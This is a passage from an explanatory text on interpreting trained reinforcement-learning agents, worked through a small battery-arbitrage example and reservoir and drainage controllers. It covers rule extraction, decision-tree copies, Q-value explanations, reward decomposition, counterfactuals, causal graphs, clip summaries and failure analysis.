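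One experiment involved two robots that fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. Among the rules was one to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Veronese and colleagues measure the match with an activation rate:

activation rate of an action = times the agent took it and the rules implied it / times the agent took it

For the full set of rules, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, averaged over ten training runs, so the rules still miss most of what the robots do. The rules for loading a shelf matched much better than those for moving or turning, and their rate stayed high when the researchers tested them in larger warehouses.

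They explain the difference by saying that movements are interchangeable, since three left turns equal one right turn, while only loading picks up a shelf. The vocabulary could also be the cause. It has no term for the direction a robot faces, so unless "north" means "ahead", nobody can tell from these facts whether moving forward brings the robot closer to a shelf. Adding the robot's heading and relearning the rules would show which explanation is right.

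The activation rate is also a lenient measure. It does not count cases where the rules imply an action that the agent did not take, so rules that implied every action in every state would score 100%. ILASP's examples discourage such rules, but a high score does not rule them out. The researchers also did not use the rules to control the robots, so the return the rules would earn is unknown.

In a driving experiment, the rules captured speeding up and slowing down better than keeping a constant speed, which the car does in many different situations. Storage agents would share this problem because they hold for unrelated reasons. The small battery's agent holds when it is empty at a price of 60 and when it is full at a price of 20, and a short rule for holding would have to cover both.

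The rules can still help compare policies. Veronese and colleagues measured how often two sets of rules imply different actions in the same states. In the warehouse and in a pursuit game, the rules kept changing after the return had levelled off. In the game, the rules of two agents with the same task differed from each other almost as much as either set differed from their opponent's. The researchers suggest that each agent learned to guard a different location. But the rules match the agents so loosely that some of the differences may come from the rule search rather than the policies.

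### How small a copy has to be

Someone can always trace a single action from the top of a tree to a leaf, which takes at most as many tests as the tree has levels, but understanding the policy requires keeping the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can trace the actions of VIPER's larger trees but can't work them out unaided.

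In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, a tree with 15 levels has about 1,800 tests for each agent, and one with 20 levels has about 4,200. These trees are too large to read as a whole, but any one action needs at most 15 or 20 tests, so they are useful for auditing individual decisions. To summarise the policy, the researchers count how often the tests use each input, and the distance to the nearest target is the most common, at 18%. This summary is again a ranking of inputs, and it leaves out the conditions that made a tree attractive.

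An investigator can look for a compromise between simplicity and agreement by fitting trees of increasing size and plotting agreement and return against the number of tests. For the small battery, a tree with one test gives 67% agreement and the full profit, while a tree with three tests gives 100% agreement and the same profit. The one-test tree is enough to explain the earnings, but an operator who is penalized for impossible trades also needs the other two tests.

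If even a large tree loses most of the return, as in the hopping robot's case, the agent's policy may have no short description in terms of single inputs. Slanted tests or a better vocabulary may help more than extra levels. An operator who mainly wants a readable controller can skip the copying and train a tree directly for return. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) does this and obtains results competitive with copied trees. Fidelity is not an issue with this approach because the tree is the policy.

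## Reading what the agent expects to gain

A decision tree can show that an agent buys at 20 with one unit in store, but not what the agent expects to gain. An agent trained by Q-learning estimates the return from every action, so an investigator can compare the estimates for the action it took and one it rejected. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation because it shows why the agent chose one action over another.

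### Buying, holding and selling

To compare actions in the small battery, the agent needs to know how much each storage level is worth at the start of the next hour, before it sees the next price. With V₀, V₁ and V₂ for zero, one and two units, the best policy gives three equations. In each, the first half covers a price of 20 and the second a price of 60:

V₀ = ½(−20 + 0.9V₁) + ½(0.9V₀)

V₁ = ½(−20 + 0.9V₂) + ½(60 + 0.9V₀)

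V₂ = ½(0.9V₂) + ½(60 + 0.9V₁)

The solution gives the same values as earlier, 94.7, 137.9 and 167.4. With one unit in store and a price of 20, these values make buying worth 130.7, holding 124.1 and selling 105.2. Before rounding, buying is worth 6.5 more than holding, because the agent pays 20 now for 26.5 more in later income.

The 26.5 comes from the difference between two copies of the battery that face the same later prices, one that bought a unit and one that held. Their charge differs by one unit until one of two things happens. Two times in three, the copy that held buys a unit at 20 when the other is full, so the early purchase has only saved a later one. One time in three, the copy that bought sells a unit at 60 when the other is empty. After discounting, the saved purchases contribute 11.3 and the extra sales 15.2. The purchase would lose money without the chance of an extra sale.

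Q-values also show how much a choice matters, which helps an investigator pick the moments worth watching in a long record.

### The marginal value of storage

The same values give the marginal value of storage, the extra return expected from one more unit. For a unit carried into the next hour, it is

m(level) = γ[V(level + 1) − V(level)]

In the small battery, the first unit is worth 38.9 and the second 26.5. The agent should buy a unit if the price is below its value, and sell a unit if the price is above its value. If the price is 30 for a single hour and then returns to its usual pattern, the agent should buy when the battery is empty, hold when it has one unit and sell when it is full. In van de Ven and colleagues' terms, the target level at a price of 30 is one unit. With a discount of 0.7, the second unit is worth only 16.8, so the best policy sells from a full battery even at a price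 of 20.

An investigator can get these values from the Q-values by removing the immediate payment:

value of another unit = price + Q(buy) − Q(hold)

The agent should stop selling its last unit at a price of 38.9. Subtracting the values of two states at the current price instead gives the wrong threshold. At a price of 60, having one unit rather than none raises the expected return by 60, because the agent can sell it immediately. At 20, it raises the expected return by 26.5.

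Hydropower planners have long used the same quantity under the name "water value". *Opprinnelsen til vannverdiberegningen* (Aam, 2016), a history of the method, traces it to a 1944 article by the French engineer Pierre Massé and reports that Swedish power companies have used it since the late 1950s. Planners calculate the value backwards from the end of the study period, usually in weekly steps. In Norway they commonly calculate it at 51 reservoir levels, from empty to full, and release water when the market price exceeds it. The value of an extra unit of water approaches the cost of rationing electricity when the reservoir is nearly empty and is zero when the reservoir overflows.

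*Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) defines the water value as the amount by which one more unit of stored water reduces expected future operating cost. Planners usually count costs and agents count rewards, so this reduction corresponds to an increase in an agent's expected future reward. The paper's release rule has the same form as the battery's. The operator keeps releasing water, up to the turbines' limit, as long as the next unit is worth more released now than stored.

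An operator can check an agent's decisions by comparing its valuations with market prices. For example, an agent that runs a reservoir might value stored water at 80 per MWh. If the market price is 60, the agent's decision to hold water back follows from its valuation. If the price is 100 and the agent still holds water back, either a constraint prevents the release or the agent's actions don't match its values.

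Energy losses and wear separate the buying price from the selling price. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) gives the formulas for a battery with one-way efficiency η, wear cost M per unit, and marginal value v:

buy below ηv − M

sell above v/η + M

If v is 50 near the current level, η is 0.95 and M is 5, the battery should buy below 42.5, sell above 57.6 and hold in between. An operator who compared the price only with 50 would wrongly conclude that the agent was missing trades.

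It is harder to judge whether the valuation itself is right. According to *Water values* (2025), from the Norwegian regulator NVE, reservoirs may run empty before winter ends if producers value water too low. If they value it too high, too much water remains in spring and some flows past the turbines unused. These symptoms take a season to appear, so planners also compare models. For the Manantali reservoir in the Senegal River basin, Affognon and colleagues obtained an average of $79.25 per MWh from their own model and $81.66 from another. But stored water matters most in dry periods, which their simulated inflows represented poorly, so the agreement supports the general scale of the values but not their accuracy in a drought.

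Disagreement between models isn't proof of a bad policy either. *Opportunity Costing in the NZEM* (Read, 2022), a report on the New Zealand electricity market, notes that models based on the same principles produce quite different water-value curves. Raising a whole curve often has little effect on total costs. The system settles at a higher storage level, with fewer shortages and more spilled water. An operator who finds that an agent values water above the planners' figure should therefore simulate how the higher value affects cost, spill and shortage before correcting the agent.

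The marginal value can also describe policies that have no Q-values. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (Srinivasa and Bhatia, 2026) trains a deep Q-network to run a chiller and a store of cold water, using a year of data from a residential tower in Hyderabad. The paper compares the network with three simple rules and ranks all the policies by how much each implicitly values stored cooling. Running the chiller as little as possible implies that stored cooling has no value, while always storing as much as possible implies that its value is infinite. The third rule falls between these two. It uses the store whenever the store alone can meet demand, and otherwise runs the chiller hard enough to refill it.

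Srinivasa and Bhatia argue that this middle rule assigns a lower value to storage than the best policy does, because it doesn't account for future prices and demand. This can't be true in every hour, because the rule refills the store even when electricity is expensive, which implies a higher value for stored cooling than the best policy assigns in those hours. They also report that the rule performs almost as well as the trained agent, so two policies can have similar total costs even if they assign different values to storage.

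### Wrong or missing values

An agent's value estimates can be wrong even when its action is right, because the action depends only on the order of the Q-values. If the small battery's agent overestimated every Q-value by 50, it would act exactly as before. The explanation, however, depends on the differences between the Q-values. If the agent estimated 180 for buying, 170 for holding and 110 for selling, it would still buy, but an investigator would calculate that the second unit is worth 30 instead of 26.5.

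Q-learning tends to overestimate returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the update uses the largest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 100 and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the larger estimate averages 105. The survey adds that a network's training error can fall almost to zero while its values remain inaccurate across much of the state space. In most training runs of deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games, value estimates temporarily rose by more than 10%, and such spikes may not appear in the logged training error.

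A common remedy is to train two networks and use the lower estimate, but too much caution causes its own errors. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two actions whose true returns are 1 and 2. If the better action is more uncertain, a large enough penalty for uncertainty ranks it below the other. In the small battery, an error of 7 is enough to make holding look better than buying.

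The errors also appear outside simulations. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared an existing method's value estimates with the returns that real robots later achieved on five tasks. On every task, the estimates were too high in stretches where the robot was performing poorly, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

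But an agent with inaccurate value estimates can still have a good policy. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) compared several training methods on simulated walking robots. On a four-legged robot, the method with the largest gap between estimated and actual returns also earned the highest return. This can happen partly because an actor-critic agent's value network guides the policy during training, but the trained agent does not use it to choose actions. Its estimates are therefore evidence of what training rewarded, but may not match what the policy does.

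The most direct check is to simulate each action many times and average the returns, as with a surprising action on a policy map. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) did this with 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, then compared a network against the averages, which it treated as the true values. The same approach works for an agent with no value network, including one trained by direct policy search. It measures the return the policy earns in the simulator, which may differ from what the agent expected, and the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

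Using the same later prices for both actions reduces the number of runs needed. In the small battery, it takes about 20 pairs of runs for buying's advantage of 6.5 to be two standard errors above zero, compared with about 120 pairs when each run has separate prices.

If simulation is too slow to repeat for every decision, an investigator can train a new value network for the finished policy. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* did this by freezing the policy and training new value networks from random starting weights.

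Another option is to build the controller around a valuation from the start. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Storage Price Arbitrage via Opportunity Value Function Prediction*, first used past New York prices to calculate what each additional unit of charge would have been worth with perfect foresight. They then trained a network to predict these values from recent prices. The controller chooses the most profitable trade given the current price and the predicted values, so the valuation is the actual reason for the action. It earned 65% to 90% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. It also earned 18% to 30% more than a Q-learning agent, but that agent used a table of states, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

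Outsiders can estimate what stored energy is worth to a controller even when they cannot query it. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) did this for large Australian batteries, many of which use bidding software from the same few suppliers. The study estimated the value of stored energy to each battery and recalculated the market outcome with slightly different bids. During the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of competitors' batteries that used the same software supplier. The effect appeared only where the supplier controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price.

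Such a conclusion depends on the estimated value, because a battery may hold back only because it expects a better price later. Eschenbaum therefore calculated how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain the bids, and found that it would have to exceed any change in the estimated values across the study's checks. Eschenbaum also repeated the analysis with 500 randomly matched groups of batteries from different suppliers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups. The results don't show whether anyone designed the software to behave this way.

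### Separating the kinds of reward

A Q-value adds everything together. If a reservoir agent prefers a large release, its Q-values don't reveal whether it expects more income or less flood damage. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types and train one Q-value for each. The agent still chooses the action with the largest total:

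Q(s, a) = Q_income(s, a) + Q_flood(s, a) + Q_wear(s, a)

This requires a change in training. Ordinary Q-learning, run separately for each type, calculates each Q-value as if the agent will go on to take the best action for that type alone. An agent trained this way in a small grid world stopped beside a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-value for gold was calculated as if it would collect the gold next, and its Q-value for treasure as if it would take the treasure next, so the sum counted both, even though taking the treasure ended the game.

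Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every type using the same next action *a⁺*, the one with the largest total:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here *c* is the type of reward. With a table of Q-values and enough experience in every state, each type's Q-value provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. There is no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world the learned values came very close to the exact ones. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods.

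Subtracting the Q-values of two actions, type by type, gives a list of reasons for and against. With many types the list is long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce it to a minimal sufficient explanation:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action.
2. Take its advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that total. These are the deciding reasons in favour.
3. Leave out the smallest of these advantages and add up the rest.
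4. Find the fewest disadvantages whose sum exceeds this reduced total. They show why every advantage on the list was necessary.

The following reservoir example is invented. A storm is forecast, and the agent chooses a large release over a small one.

| Type of reward | Large release | Small release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood damage | −20 | −55 | +35 |
| Low river flow downstream | −2 | −16 | +14 |
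| Income | 180 | 210 | −30 |
| Later water shortage | −19 | −12 | −7 |
| Wear on the gates | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Total | 131 | 122 | +9 |

The disadvantages add up to 40. Preventing flood damage is worth 35, which is not enough to justify the release, but that and the better river flow are together worth 49. The important disadvantages are lost income and later shortage, because their total of 37 exceeds the 35 from preventing flood damage, so the explanation leaves out wear. An operator who had assumed that the agent was only avoiding a flood would learn that the better river flow made the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

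The method can also reveal problems with the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied it to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft. To help the agent learn, the designers had added small rewards for approaching the pad and slowing down. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these extra rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices. In an agent trained with the separate method, some Q-values for penalties were large and positive, which cannot be correct because a penalty never adds to the return. The researchers traced this error, which would not have been visible in the total Q-value, to the optimiser that adjusts the network's weights.

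A storage agent's reward often divides naturally into parts, such as profit and penalties. Kang and colleagues suggested that their agent discharged a nearly full battery to avoid the penalty for overfilling. Separate Q-values for profit and penalties would test this. If the suggestion is right, the penalty Q-values should account for the agent's preference for discharging. An investigator can also test a trained agent without retraining it, by simulating both discharging and the alternative and recording the profit and penalties from each separately.

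The separate values are still predictions and can be wrong in the same ways as a total Q-value. They also depend on the penalties the designer set for floods, shortages and wear. If the designer set the flood penalty too low, the agent would accept too many floods, even if the explanation of its choices was accurate. User studies have tested whether these explanations help people understand agents better.

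### The nearest state with a different action

Some operators would rather know what would have changed the agent's mind. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the state that leads to a different action:

find the state s′ closest to s for which π(s′) ≠ π(s)

With one unit stored and a price of 20, the small battery's agent would have held if the battery had been full, and sold if the price had been 60. Which of these two states is closer to the actual one depends on how the investigator weighs one unit of charge against a price difference of 40. Gradients have the same scaling problem.

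If the price can take any value for one hour, the best action changes from buying to holding at 26.5, the marginal value of the second unit, and from holding to selling at 38.9, the marginal value of the first. The counterfactual "it would have held if the price had been above 26.5" therefore expresses the agent's valuation in terms an operator can check. Finding the switching price requires only the policy, so an investigator can find it for a controller whose workings are secret by querying the controller at different prices.

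A counterfactual state can be numerically close to the actual one but impossible in practice, like the sunny midnights in an averaged map. It can also take too long to reach. A small battery can fill within an hour, but a large reservoir may need a whole wet season to rise ten metres, so an operator could not act on a counterfactual about a fuller reservoir. Searching only recorded states avoids impossible combinations but misses some nearer states. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods remain under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning.

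### Causal graphs

A counterfactual state shows how an input affects the action, but not how the action's effects spread through the system. Causal graphs are meant to show both, using arrows from causes to effects. In an early version by Madumal and colleagues, experts had to draw the arrows. Yu and colleagues later learned the arrows from data, using statistical tests that become very slow as the number of variables grows.

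Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, propose a faster method. It works as follows:

1. Experts choose variables that people can understand. In MicroRTS, a simple war game, these are the numbers of each side's buildings and units.
2. The trained agent plays many games while the program records the variables.
3. For every pair of variables, a statistical model made of many small decision trees predicts how one changes with the other, while adjusting for the rest.
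4. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

One graph summarises all the games, and a local graph shows the strength of each effect in a particular situation. To test the local graphs, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the agent's actions and compared the results with two simpler models:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
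|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Two-player Pong | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Small version of MicroRTS | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

Building a graph took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for the older tests. But the accuracy figures cover only cases where the graph had an arrow leading to the action, so they do not show how often the graph gave no explanation. Good predictions also do not prove that the arrows are causal, since a variable can predict an action without influencing it.

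Eight experienced players of strategy games also tried the system. With the local graphs, they correctly answered all eight questions about what would happen next, compared with four of eight when they had SHAP values and access to earlier moments in the game. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as exploratory evidence. One player needed help to understand two arrows that formed a loop.

The method depends heavily on the experts' choice of variables. It assumes these include everything that affects both a cause and its effect. Zhang and colleagues had to add elapsed time as a variable, because events that happen at the same stage of a game could otherwise appear to cause each other. Leaving out the hour would create the same problem for a battery. Humidity and price both follow the time of day, so the graph might contain an arrow between them.

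Some arrows in the causal graph also describe the environment rather than the agent. In MicroRTS, barracks lead to more soldiers under the game's rules, whoever is playing. The effect of charging a battery on its storage level is equally well known. An investigator who can query the policy can learn how price affects the action by changing the price directly, without a causal model. A learned graph is more useful for effects that pass through several uncertain steps. For example, a reservoir release changes the risk of flooding downstream, which in turn affects the agent's later releases.

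## Following the agent over time to find its habits and failures

A Q-value or a counterfactual explains one decision, but some patterns only show up across several decisions. Suppose a drainage agent starts a pump when the storage tank is nearly empty and no rain is falling. On its own, this decision looks like a waste of electricity. If heavy rain arrives an hour later, and the pump also ran early before previous storms, the agent probably has a habit of making room for rain.

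In closed loop, the agent's actions help determine which states it encounters. An agent that empties its tank before every storm rarely faces heavy rain with a full tank, so its action in that state reveals little about how it handles storms. The run-down policy's battery is empty half the time because of its own earlier sales.

To check for a habit, an investigator can align the records of many storms at the moment the rain began and plot the average tank level over the preceding hours. A falling level suggests that the agent prepares for rain, although it might simply pump at night because power is cheap then. A stronger test is to delete the forecast and see whether the early action stops. The same test would suit the 16:00 discharge that Kang and colleagues explain from a single day, which is too little to establish a habit.

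No one can watch a year of an agent's operation, so researchers select short clips, condense the record into a graph, or search it for the conditions that precede bad results.

### Selecting clips

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects the moments when the agent's choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between the best and worst Q-values in each state. VIPER uses the same gap to choose training examples for its trees.

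The program runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of the most important states. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one on the list, the new state replaces it. The program also saves the steps just before and after each state, because a single frame is hard to interpret. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games to produce five clips of 40 steps each.

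In the small battery, the gap is largest for the two sales, at 54.5 with one unit in store and 33.5 when full. The gap for buying a second unit is 25.5, so a viewer might see purchases only if they fell in the same clips as sales.

The ranking also depends on which actions are possible. The agent can buy at 60 when the battery is half full, but not when it is full. Buying at that price is a terrible choice, so it widens the gap between the best and worst actions. If we compare selling with the second-best action instead of the worst, selling gains 21.1 with one unit in store and 33.5 with two, so the order reverses. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions.

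Forty participants compared three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took more risks early in the game.

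Important moments can resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also developed a version that compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list. This leaves room for less important but different situations. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, it raised the odds of a correct choice between the two weaker agents about fourfold over the original version. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent.

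Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the two stronger agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may not realise how much a short summary omits.

Newer methods, including the written policy summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025), still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. But it can hide an agent's weaknesses. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that moments with large Q-value gaps tend to represent an agent's best performance, and adds other criteria to show its limitations. For example, once a drainage agent's tank is full and the streets are flooding, every action may lead to the same damage. The gap is then close to zero, so HIGHLIGHTS omits the flood from its summary.

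The clips can also make a good agent and a bad one look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act similarly in the most important states, so it builds summaries from the states where their policies disagree. For the run-down and reserve policies, such a summary would show the half-full battery, where they always choose different actions.

### Condensing the record into a graph

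A state graph shows how often one situation leads to another, which clips of example behaviour do not. It groups similar states and connects the groups with arrows, each labelled with the probability of that transition. Saulières counts nine papers that represent a trained policy as a graph.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, construct one as follows:

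1. Collect recorded steps and discard any in which the finished policy would act differently.
2. Put the states into groups according to the agent's action.
3. In each group, measure how strongly each yes-or-no feature, such as "the tank is full", affects the expected return.
4. Split the group with the strongest effect by that feature, and repeat until every remaining effect is below a chosen limit.
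5. Count how often the agent moves from each group to every other group, and convert the counts into probabilities.

The split in step 4 prevents some false paths. If the small battery's states are grouped only by action, a purchase appears to follow a hold a quarter of the time. But a purchase never directly follows a hold with a full battery, and it directly follows half of the holds with an empty one. The method separates these two states because their expected returns differ, at 150.7 with a full battery and 85.2 with an empty one.

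Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task in which the agent makes an item from parts that may themselves require other parts. The number of states ranged from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of parts. In versions with 32,768 states, the graph correctly showed whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time, even when the researchers built it from only a tenth of the states. It also predicted the agent's later actions correctly when the task involved no chance. When parts could be lost at random, its predictions were less accurate for actions further ahead, partly because the graph is based on the assumption that the next group depends only on the present one.

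The method may produce much larger graphs for storage systems, because expected return usually rises with each extra unit stored. Topin and Veloso suggest setting the limit in step 4 to the smallest difference between the best and second-best actions. For the small battery, that limit is 6.5, which would put each of its six states in its own group. A battery with hundreds of levels could produce a long chain of groups in which the agent always takes the same action. Grouping by action and by a few broad storage bands would be easier to read, though less accurate.

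Even a small graph can reveal a habit. The arrows would go between empty and one unit under the run-down policy, and between one unit and full under the reserve policy.

### Searching for the conditions behind bad results

An investigator who wants to find failures can start with the bad results and look for what they have in common. The basic measure is a conditional probability:

P(bad result | condition) = cases with both / cases with the condition

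If this is much higher than the overall probability of a bad result, the condition deserves attention. For the small battery, a missed sale can count as a bad result, meaning that the price is 60 but the battery is empty. The probability of a missed sale in the next hour depends on the last two prices:

| Last two prices | Best policy | Run-down policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any price, then 20 | 0 | 0 |
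| 20, then 60 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 60, then 60 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All cases | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Both policies do badly after two high prices in a row. The battery's limited capacity causes this, since each policy sells whenever it can and two hours are enough to empty it. But after a low price and then a high one, the run-down policy misses a sale three times as often as the best policy because it never stores a second unit. We can find both problems from the conditional probability, but we need the comparison with a better policy to tell which one the agent could have avoided.

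In larger systems, the investigator also has to decide which conditions to try. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), which studies navigation agents, uses a language model to suggest measurable features that might explain why some attempts fail. It keeps a feature only if success rates differ enough between attempts with low and high values of it, and if it adds something to the features already found. Such a search should end with a test on new runs, because an investigator who tries 40 irrelevant conditions and accepts any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance will find about two that seem to matter.

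Researchers have applied conditional probabilities to two agents that control a real urban drainage system. Its sewers carry sewage and rainwater, and in heavy rain they can flood streets or overflow into rivers. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), and the other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps. Both reduced flooding and overflows more than the system's existing rule-based control.

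The researchers began with Sobol shares and tree surrogates. The DQN agent was particularly sensitive to rainfall and to flow in the pipes, while the PPO agent was sensitive to all its inputs. The trees indicated that the PPO agent was easier to understand but that the DQN agent looked further ahead. The two results for the DQN agent are consistent, because rainfall and flow can indicate that water is coming before the level in a tank rises. But sensitivity to rainfall does not prove foresight, since an agent could respond to rain only after it starts. A record of when each agent opened gates or started pumps, relative to when the water arrived, would be more direct evidence.

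The conditional probabilities identified three situations in which the agents were ineffective:

- The system's storage was already full.
- The peak flow had already passed the gates and pumps that the agents controlled.
- A large amount of water entered one place at the same time.

An operator can use this list to decide when to stop relying on the agent and send out crews or warn residents. The list does not show whether a better agent would have prevented the damage.

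### Faults of the policy and limits of the drains

The agent's earlier actions may have contributed to these situations, even though all three look like limits of the drains. No controller can store water in a full tank or hold back a peak that has already passed, but the tank may be full because the agent failed to empty it before the storm, and the peak may have passed because the agent opened a gate too late. The investigator therefore has to go back to a time when the agent still had a choice and check whether other actions would have led to a better result.

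*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) applies this principle to agents that use websites. It first checks whether any sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, could complete the task. If none could, it attributes the failure to the environment. In a drainage system some flooding may be unavoidable, so the equivalent check is to estimate how much less water would have spilled under another sequence of actions.

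*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of this kind, simulating ten real storms on a combined sewer network in eastern China with two pumping stations and seven pumps. The existing rules start a pump only when the tank reaches a set level. A new controller uses language models to read official weather warnings and can start pumps before the rain. The new controller isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, but the same benchmark would work for one.

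The benchmark is model predictive control, which simulates the coming half-hour, searches for the best pump settings, applies them for ten minutes and then repeats the search. Tian and colleagues gave it perfect rain forecasts and complete knowledge of the water in the network. It reduced flooding and overflows by 78.9% to 95.3% compared with the existing rules. These are the combined volumes for three of the storms, in thousands of cubic metres:

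| Storm | Existing rules | Language-model controller | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 146.9 | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 8 | 179.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 |
| 9 | 207.7 | 64.2 | 34.2 |

The language-model controller spilled 45,900 cubic metres in storm 8, and different pump settings could have prevented at least 22,200 of that. In storm 7, the benchmark spilled only 1,300 cubic metres less than the controller.

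Some of the remaining 22,100 cubic metres in storm 7 may have been avoidable. Predictive control looked only 30 minutes ahead, so it could not plan to empty a tank two hours before the rain. Comparing the agent with it can prove that some of the damage was avoidable, but not that the rest was unavoidable. A search over the whole storm would give a firmer limit on how much could have been avoided.

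The comparison can also be unfair if the agent has less information than predictive control. If predictive control prevents a flood only because it knows the exact rainfall in advance, the agent may have failed because its forecast was poor. Repeating the search with the agent's own forecast and measurements would show whether the failure came from missing information or a bad policy. In Tian and colleagues' tests, each predictive-control decision took more than 1,000 seconds, longer than the ten minutes available, so this version is useful for judging past decisions but too slow to run the pumps.

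The investigator can apply the same approach to the three situations. For a full tank, they can restart the simulation from several hours earlier in the storm and try pumping sooner. For a missed peak, they have to restart it from before the water reaches the gates. When a lot of water arrives in one place, they can test whether holding some of it upstream would have spread the flow. They can also enlarge the tank or the local pipe in the simulator and leave the policy unchanged. If the flooding stops, capacity contributed to it, although a better policy might have prevented it with the original equipment.

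Comparing several agents is easier but less conclusive. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) examined agents trained with different algorithms on three standard control tasks. Many failures clustered under similar conditions regardless of the training algorithm, and the paper concludes that these patterns depend largely on the environment. Other failures were scattered. A shared failure can still be avoidable, because the agents may have the same flawed reward or lack the same input.

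If one agent controlling a city's drains keeps a street dry in a storm and another lets it flood, the drains had enough capacity to prevent the flood, so that storm is a good place to look for faults in the second agent's policy. *Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control* trained five agents for a city in eastern China. All five reduced flooding and overflows, but to different degrees and through different sequences of actions. The paper then combined the agents with predictive control in a voting system, which selected safer actions than a single agent did.

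### Trade-offs between objectives

An agent sometimes does worse on one goal to do better on another. For example, a reservoir agent that keeps the water low to prevent floods will earn less from electricity, and an operator may want to know which of its habits produce that balance. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify these habits by removing one kind of behaviour at a time from the examples used to train a copy of the agent.

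They tested the method on three simulated robots, each with two objectives. The original agent, which they call the expert, receives a pair of weights that specify how much each objective matters. For each of three pairs, the method works as follows:

1. Run the expert for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with a 5% chance of a random action at each step.
2. Cut the records into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
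3. Convert each segment into a list of numbers with the expert's own network, and group similar lists into clusters.
4. Train one copy of the expert on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. Compare the returns of the copies for each objective.

The segments come from the trained expert, not from its original training data, so the method examines the expert's current behaviour and does not trace how the expert learned it.

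For objective *i*, the relative change after removing a cluster is

ΔRᵢ = (return of the full copy − return without the cluster) / return of the full copy

and the cluster's influence on the trade-off is

score = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The score is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and harms the other.

The clearest results come from a running robot that has to balance speed against energy use. With equal weights, the returns were:

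| Copy | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%. Removing cluster 2 had the opposite effect. (The paper's discussion reverses the effect of removing cluster 0, contradicting its table.) These results are consistent with the clusters' typical segments, which show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long, fast strides in cluster 2. Cluster 1 fits less well, because Rajapakse and colleagues also describe its strides as fast, yet the copy trained without it was faster. This may be because cluster 1 is faster than cluster 0 but slower than the average segment.

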